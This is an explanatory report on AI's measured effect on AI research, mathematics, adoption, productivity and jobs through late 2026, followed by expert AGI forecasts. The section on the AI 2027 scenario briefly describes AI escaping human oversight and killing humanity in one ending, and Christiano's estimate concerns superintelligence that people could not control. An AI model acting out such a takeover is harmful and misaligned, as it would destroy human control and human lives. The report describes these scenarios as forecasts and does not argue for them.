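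Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and deciding who leads a project takes judgment. If Claude plans and runs fifty experiments on a question that a person chose, either could reasonably count as the leader.

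Amounts of code are easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that each line is as useful as before and that the code is no wordier. This assumption is doubtful because AI can easily produce long code, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people judge their own productivity poorly.

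OpenAI has published more detail. In November it reported that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The iXBT article gives results by type of work:

| Type of work | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
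| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily even though they fail so often. The median researcher's agents cost about \$2,400 a day in October at public prices, and over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These answers are guesses too, but comparing AI with resources whose value the team already knows is probably easier than estimating a productivity multiple.

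People still supplied most of the important ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Those who worked on the first stage said they had developed some with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Employees also thought they were better than AI at choosing what to investigate, although one doubted this would last.

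Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that the popular charts of AI progress are misleading. He estimates that in real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Task lengths based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

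Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, while a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Even if that accounts for a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap remains, which messy instructions and unclear goals could easily explain.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts. OpenAI's figures support this at a high success rate but much less at a lower one. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two groups of tasks, with about three hours as the typical length of the shorter ones and six hours for the longer, gives these rough results:

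| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed half the time | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. This calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks and extends the curve to much shorter ones. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the calculation suggests that METR and Naam could both be right, with AI getting much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly better at reliably finishing short ones.

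The benefit of a higher success rate on long tasks depends on how easily people can spot bad results. If they are easy to spot, a researcher can run four agents on the same problem and keep the best result. A hospital that can't easily spot a bad treatment plan needs reliability, so it benefits much less. AI research seems closer to the first case for now, at least where a quick experiment can show whether an idea works.

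### Mathematics as a field in transition

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where people can check AI's work, and AI's role in it has changed quickly. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with enough time, but AlphaEvolve let one small team cover dozens of problems in several areas. The team still chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and found that encouraging the system seemed to help.

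The Brief (2026) reports that by May 2026 another system had solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A language model proposed each proof, and Lean, a proof-checking language, verified every step. Each problem cost hundreds of dollars. Language models often produce convincing arguments that contain a mistake. Lean rejects those automatically, so the system could try many proofs before a mathematician had to read one.

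In August, Anthropic announced a result on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a particular function (the points where it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would reveal a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. An unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had previously proved.

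The new bound is a large advance on a related problem. Scientific American reported that it impressed mathematicians but brought the hypothesis itself no closer to a proof. A percentage can mislead here because the hypothesis allows no exceptions. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line, in the sense mathematicians use for infinite sets, would leave room for infinitely many rare exceptions.

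Claude built on decades of work by human mathematicians. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied its paper, confirmed the result and wrote a shorter explanation for experts. Claude also produced a formal proof that a computer could check, so outsiders can verify the logic without trusting Anthropic, which employed both reviewers.

The claims from the autumn are bigger. Patel says that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a \$1 million award, and Rodriguez writes of such problems, in the plural, being solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, normally waits at least two years after publication and requires that mathematicians generally accept a solution, so no proof from 2026 can have met its requirements yet. Such a proof may still be correct, and a complete formal proof would be strong evidence long before the institute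 decides.

Even with machine checking, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement is easy to mistake for success. Mathematicians also decide which questions matter. If AI produces proofs faster than they can read them, human reading may become the bottleneck, as it may in the courts.

Rodriguez reports that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even as systems attempt far more important problems. Benchmarks can therefore understate progress as well as exaggerate it. METR thinks progress may be even faster than it estimates, partly because of evidence that Anthropic's index has sometimes understated real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. Comparable advances will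 be much harder to recognize in most other professions, which have neither a record of famous unsolved problems nor anything like Lean.

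## Adoption, productivity and jobs so far

In most professions, evidence of how much work has moved to AI comes from surveys, company records and payrolls. AI has spread quickly, but most people use it for a small part of their work. Gains in speed on individual tasks have led to much smaller gains in finished products, and the clearest signs of lost jobs are among workers in their early twenties.

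### How many people use AI, and how much

The answer depends heavily on what researchers count. All the figures below are for the United States.

| What researchers counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | September 2025 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% | November 2025 |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 |
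| Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | 23% | Late 2024 |
| Workers who used it every workday | 9% | Late 2024 |
| Share of all work hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% | Early 2026 |

The jump from 10% to 17.3% comes mostly from a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for marketing or accounts. By that measure, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any business function" instead. The data can't confirm a boom that autumn, though a graph that joins the two series seems to show one.

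The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Most firms are small, so *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gets 18% when it counts firms equally and 32% when it weights them by employment. The survey's main weakness is that it counts a firm as a user whether one bookkeeper asks a chatbot for help or software answers every customer.

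Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that many were. Slightly more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and actual use was a little lower. These figures provide no evidence that AI has been spreading faster than managers intended.

The consulting firm McKinsey ran an online survey, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, that asked about AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above \$1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. The large organizations supplied 36% of the responses, so about 28%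 of all respondents reported scaling agents somewhere. But IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the highest figure for any one function at 12%, for IT, so an organization can be scaling agents while most of its departments have none. Each respondent described a whole organization, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

Counts of ChatGPT's users are larger but less informative about work. Sam Altman put the number at 800 million a week in October 2025, which includes students and anyone who asks a single question unrelated to work.

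A nationally representative survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming comes closer to measuring cognitive work. It found that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. With home use included, AI had spread faster than either the computer or the internet. This comparison favors AI somewhat, because people could use it on computers they already had. It also counts a person who asks one question a week as a full user. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) adds electric motors to the comparison but measures them by their capacity in factories, which comes closer to measuring how much work they did.

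In the same survey, 23% of workers in late 2024 had used AI in the past week, but it assisted with only 1% to 5% of all work hours and saved 1.4% of them. Among the workers who used it, the saving averaged about 6% of their time, or roughly two and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations. For individual job tasks, the corresponding shares are more than 40% and less than 3%. An accountant who uses AI only to draft emails every morning still counts as a daily user. People who do very similar work also differ considerably in whether they use AI at all, which suggests that habits and employers' rules, as well as the systems' capabilities, limit use in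 many offices.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate that the time saved by using AI rose from 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, that is an increase from 39 to 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. If people had used all the extra time to produce more, American productivity would have risen by about half a percentage point over the year, more than steam added in Britain at its peak. But some people probably used the time to take a break or to polish work that was already good enough. The figures also rely on users' own estimates of how long the same work would have taken without AI, which can be badly wrong.

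### From faster tasks to finished products

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR tried again later that year with newer tools, but many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI or declined to take part, so the tasks where AI helped most were probably missing. Programmers who returned from the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. The slowdown in the first trial is now a poor guide to what AI does for programmers, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

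Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined earlier experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers given an assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, but the experiments were noisy, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain why METR's experts did so badly.

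Short trials can't show what happens when a company relies on AI for months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests (packages of code changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept) within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

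To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using it. One version of their model is

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 D_{it} + \beta \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \theta P_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is that developer's usual level. $D$ is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, $C$ is how many lines of code AI has already written for that person, $P$ is 1 after the target was set, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. At the usage of April 2026, starting to use AI contributed 0.14, accumulated use contributed 0.45, and the target itself contributed −0.05. The sum is 0.54, and since $e^{0.54} \approx 1.72$, output was 72% higher.

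That figure includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company in the same months. When He and colleagues adjusted for this, the gain fell to 46%, which they take as their main estimate. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole time since each person started, give only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically firm. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the study can't establish the exact size of the effect.

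The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The company did not have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but that measure would not capture defects that surface later. The gain in output was also concentrated in newer code. In projects that began before 2022, the estimated gain from using AI was about 12%, which could be due to chance. Many banks and government offices depend on much older code.

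In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from writing code to the software users download. They matched records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table applies their percentages to an imaginary group of developers.

| | Before AI | With all three generations of AI tools | Change |
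|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 1,000 | 2,800 | +180% |
| Projects | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Releases | 10 | 13 | +30% |

Before AI, this group saved 100 changes for every release, and now it saves 215. It used to publish one release for every two projects and now publishes slightly fewer. Demirer and his colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four major app stores but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews also didn't keep pace with the number of new apps.

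Demirer and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. With that value, the bottleneck formula gives a gain of at most 36%, even if AI did 60% of the work at no cost.

The gain could also shrink for other reasons. Releases come months after the first code, so some of the gain may not have appeared yet. People have limited time for apps, so total use might not have risen even if every new app had been excellent. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit may lie. The study was not randomized, and developers may well start using an AI agent because they are about to begin a large project. LeadDev and Quartz (2026) add some confusion by both reporting a 741% increase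 in lines of code and only a 20% increase in releases, perhaps because they describe only the newest tools. Either way, counting lines of code would exaggerate AI's effect on finished software many times over.

### Young workers and the case for remote work

A company whose programmers produce more may hire fewer of them or take on more projects, so the effect on jobs can't be inferred from gains in output. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines employment using a sample of records from the payroll company ADP, which covers between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026.

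They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the less exposed ones. Since $0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16% using another method, so comparing those with 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.)

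Several details are consistent with an effect of AI. The decline came from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge than knowledge gained through practice, and that new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

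But they also describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for college attendance in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, a gap that chance could explain. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a weaker pattern in the same direction.

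Remote work is the main rival explanation. New workers need more supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home (The Irish Times, *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame*, 2026). *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered alone, exposure to AI predicted a fall in junior hiring. When AI and remote work were considered together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI became much smaller and was often indistinguishable from zero. In a smaller study, Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less, and he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not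 AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work but got a different result, with the gap falling only from 18 points to 15. They count people in jobs up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler count new hires and job advertisements up to 2025. Both studies face the difficulty that most work AI can do is also work people can do from home, so any method has to rely on the few occupations where only one of these is true.

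*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. AI therefore can't have started the fall. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, and remote work can explain that only if its effect is still growing. The post proposes that both explanations are partly right, because remote work turned junior jobs into sets of digital tasks that AI could then take over. This seems the most plausible account, but also the hardest to test.

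Denmark has better data on individual workers. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many said chatbots made them more productive, and many had new tasks because of AI. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, pay and hours had not changed measurably. According to a summary of the research under its other title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the results rule out effects larger than 2%, including among heavy users and people early in their careers. The results are strong for the period they cover, but the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

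More recent American data point the same way. A study by the firms Ramp and Revelio Labs covered more than 21,000 companies up to early 2026. Those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Anders Humlum cites this as evidence that heavy users of AI are hiring more than anyone else. But a fast-growing company has more money for both software and staff, so the figure doesn't show that AI caused the hiring. It could also be consistent with the payroll study if those companies took customers from competitors, who then hired fewer people.

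Unemployment among recent graduates is weaker evidence that AI is taking jobs than headlines suggest. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that graduates were already losing ground to other workers in early 2021. More than two years later, in September 2023, only 3.7% of firms reported using AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

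### What the national statistics show

American labor productivity grew at a 3.6% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7% and hours barely changed. Quarterly figures are volatile, and over the whole year productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the average since late 2019 as 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Growth is faster than in the 2010s but has not sped up in the past year, when AI improved most. The average also covers three years before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most part of the improvement.

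The bureau's release did not give a cause for the rise, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes. Economists still describe large gains from AI spending as a hope, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report on the figures, *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث*. The lack of clear gains so far could be the early part of a productivity J-curve or a sign that the spending is failing. Workers' share of output fell to 53%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fits the prediction that AI will move income from workers to owners, but AI is only one of several possible causes.

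Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Because of retirements and the crackdown on immigration, the economy now needs few new jobs, perhaps none in some months, to keep unemployment steady.

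Press coverage of the report mentions AI in three ways. The Los Angeles Times credits investment in AI with adding jobs in factories and construction. *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Standard, cites economists who say uncertainty about AI is one reason companies leave jobs unfilled. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects hiring to slow in early 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. None of the three estimates how many jobs AI has already replaced.

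A job loss the size of the one in the payroll study would probably not show up in national figures. The fall in exposed jobs cut employment among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6%, before growth in other occupations made up for most of it. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, so the loss is less than 0.6% of all jobs over three and a half years. In an economy with roughly 160 million jobs, that is about 22,000 a month at most. By comparison, the November report revised the previous two months by 78,000. Low unemployment is good evidence against mass replacement of workers, but it can't rule out an effect of this size.

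### Which figures would separate a slow spread from a steep rise

So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast well. AI use has spread faster than working routines have changed, and people remain the bottleneck in code review, as in the courts. Time savings grew by only a third in a year when the time horizons METR measured grew severalfold.

A steep rise would also look small at first. The next table extends the series on time savings in three ways from its early 2026 level of 2.2% of work hours.

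| Assumption | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points each year | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| The same growth rate, about a third each year | 2.9% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Doubling each year | 4.3% | 8.6% | 35% |

The first two rows will be hard to tell apart before 2028, since the series sometimes falls slightly from one quarter to the next. Doubling would be obvious within a year. No doubling has happened yet, so a steep rise in the wider economy would require the trend to change. But these figures end in early 2026. If AI's abilities double about every four months, as METR's recent figures imply, they have doubled twice since then. People who find small effects today can still expect large ones. Humlum, for example, agrees with the other economists NPR interviewed that a major shift in employment is underway, according to NPR.

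Software releases and use, and the share of job tasks that workers commonly do with AI, would be more informative than the number of firms or people using AI. If AI were removing the human bottlenecks in software, releases and total use would start to catch up with the amount of code. If the bottlenecks remain, more capable tools will mostly add to the code awaiting review. The share of job tasks that at least half of workers do with AI is now below 3%. A slow spread would raise that share by a few percentage points a year, while a steep rise would take it past 25% within two or three years.

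The age of the workers affected matters more than the size of the employment gap among 22- to 25-year-olds. Remote work could explain a shortage of openings for beginners, but it would not explain job losses among experienced staff in the occupations where AI does the most work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard* should show such losses fairly early. Workers aged 26 to 30 may already show a hint of them. In one version of the payroll sample, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 7 points behind that in the least exposed. In the version that follows firms for longer, the gap is 5 points and could be chance.

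New jobs may also appear later than the losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* examines this delay by tracking established and new American firms separately from 1978 onward, and finds that each generation of new firms keeps about 80% of the jobs it starts with. A few years of job losses at established employers would therefore not show that the losses were permanent, and rising employment at young companies would be a reason to expect a recovery.

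If productivity grew 3% or 4% a year for several years, and fastest in the industries that use AI most, that would be hard to reconcile with AI spreading slowly, though a single good quarter would not be. Time savings may become a less useful measure if AI starts to replace whole jobs, because the survey covers only employed people. If a company replaced an entire department with AI, the department's hours would disappear from the survey instead of counting as time saved.

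## Surveys, forecasts and scenarios

Payroll records and productivity statistics cover only AI systems that firms have already bought, so forecasts of the next few years depend partly on expert judgment. Experts can weigh evidence that doesn't fit into any one model, and a few have seen unpublished results inside the laboratories. But none has lived through a shift like this before, so they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years. It concludes that none of the groups is especially reliable, and that their forecasts neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor give good reason to count on it.

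Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Each survey uses its own more precise definition, and the details can shift forecasts of AGI's arrival by decades.

### What a date in a survey means

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a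 system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
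|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (The multiplication isn't exact, because each figure is a median of many people's answers.)

The same panel expects large effects much sooner. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. The second figure is well above the chance they gave AGI by then, so some of them must expect enormous change from systems that don't meet the institute's definition of AGI.

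A looser definition gives very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. The sample is tiny, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. Still, some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since a system can match a well-trained person at many tasks and still do worse than the best accountants at accounting.

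Surveys also go out of date between rounds, whereas volunteers on platforms such as Metaculus post probabilities that they can revise at any time. In prediction markets, people bet money on the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written early in the year, places the central estimates for AGI from both prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power in the 2030s. But each market has its own definition of AGI, and people have little to gain now from a correct bet about 2040.

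### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey and came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

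The survey's respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when there will be a 50% chance that every occupation is fully automatable. The table combines the newest figures, from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with older ones from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
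|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says they differ because the occupation question also requires economic deployment. But that question asks when occupations could be automated, not when employers will automate them. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of the hardest job to automate, such as surgeon or judge, while "every task" doesn't bring any particular job to mind.

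The 56-year difference is a good reason not to take either date literally. The change between surveys is more informative because the question stays the same. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022. In 2016, researchers expected machines to reach the all-tasks milestone in 2061, 45 years away, but by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18 years.

Over a longer period, the dates have changed less. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from a poll whose first results appeared in 2014. Their respondents and definition were different, so the match with 2042 may be a coincidence, but forecasts of a date in the 2040s predate ChatGPT.

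### AI 2027 and its revisions

Scenarios try to describe the steps leading to an outcome, whereas surveys only estimate its date. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

In the story, AI agents improve gradually during 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has agents that program well enough to greatly speed up its research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, now calls this kind of system an automated coder. A system qualifies if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

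People still choose most of the experiments at this stage, because they are better at judging which ideas will work. The second step is a superhuman AI researcher, which judges ideas better than people do. From then on, each system does most of the design work for the next, and people can hardly follow its work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model, and the US government builds closer ties with the AI companies, much like those it has with defense contractors.

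The story has two endings. In one, the race continues, and AI eventually kills everyone to make room for more solar panels and data centers. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

Even if every step in such a story is the most likely one, the whole story can be very unlikely. If it has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the full sequence has a 17% chance. Rejecting one detail, such as the theft by China, therefore does not refute the forecast that automated research will speed up progress. The scenario is more useful for showing how events might affect one another than for predicting them. For example, a theft could make a company less willing to slow down.

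The year in the title caused similar confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

In December 2025 the group published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Newspapers presented the change as a postponement of the apocalypse. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which follows a story in The Guardian, contrasts 2027 with new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous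 coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimates, already later than 2027 when the scenario was published, were now slightly later still.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, wrote that this coverage contained substantial errors. Comparing an old most-likely year with a new median makes the change look larger than it was. To reduce confusion, the group also changed its public model to show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's.

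Their forecasts then moved earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the group's forecasters) |

The spring figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only slightly shorter timelines in August. The November change is larger than the dates suggest, because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

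METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled was the largest reason for the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland and Kokotajlo's calculation that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, Kokotajlo went from describing the world as somewhat slower than *AI 2027* to describing part of it as faster. The two descriptions aren't fully comparable, because research can speed up earlier than in the scenario while practical abilities arrive later.

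### What forecasters were saying in November 2026

In *Paul Christiano*, published on November 16, Patel (2026) interviewed the researcher who had defined slow takeoff eight years earlier. Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

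He bases this on the feedback loop in AI research, where he expects automation to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research labor. He argues that superintelligence within a year is plausible enough to make finding out whether it will happen an urgent priority, though he does not claim that it is probable. He wants companies to pause some of their research until they can protect it from theft, but his estimate assumes that the companies don't slow down.

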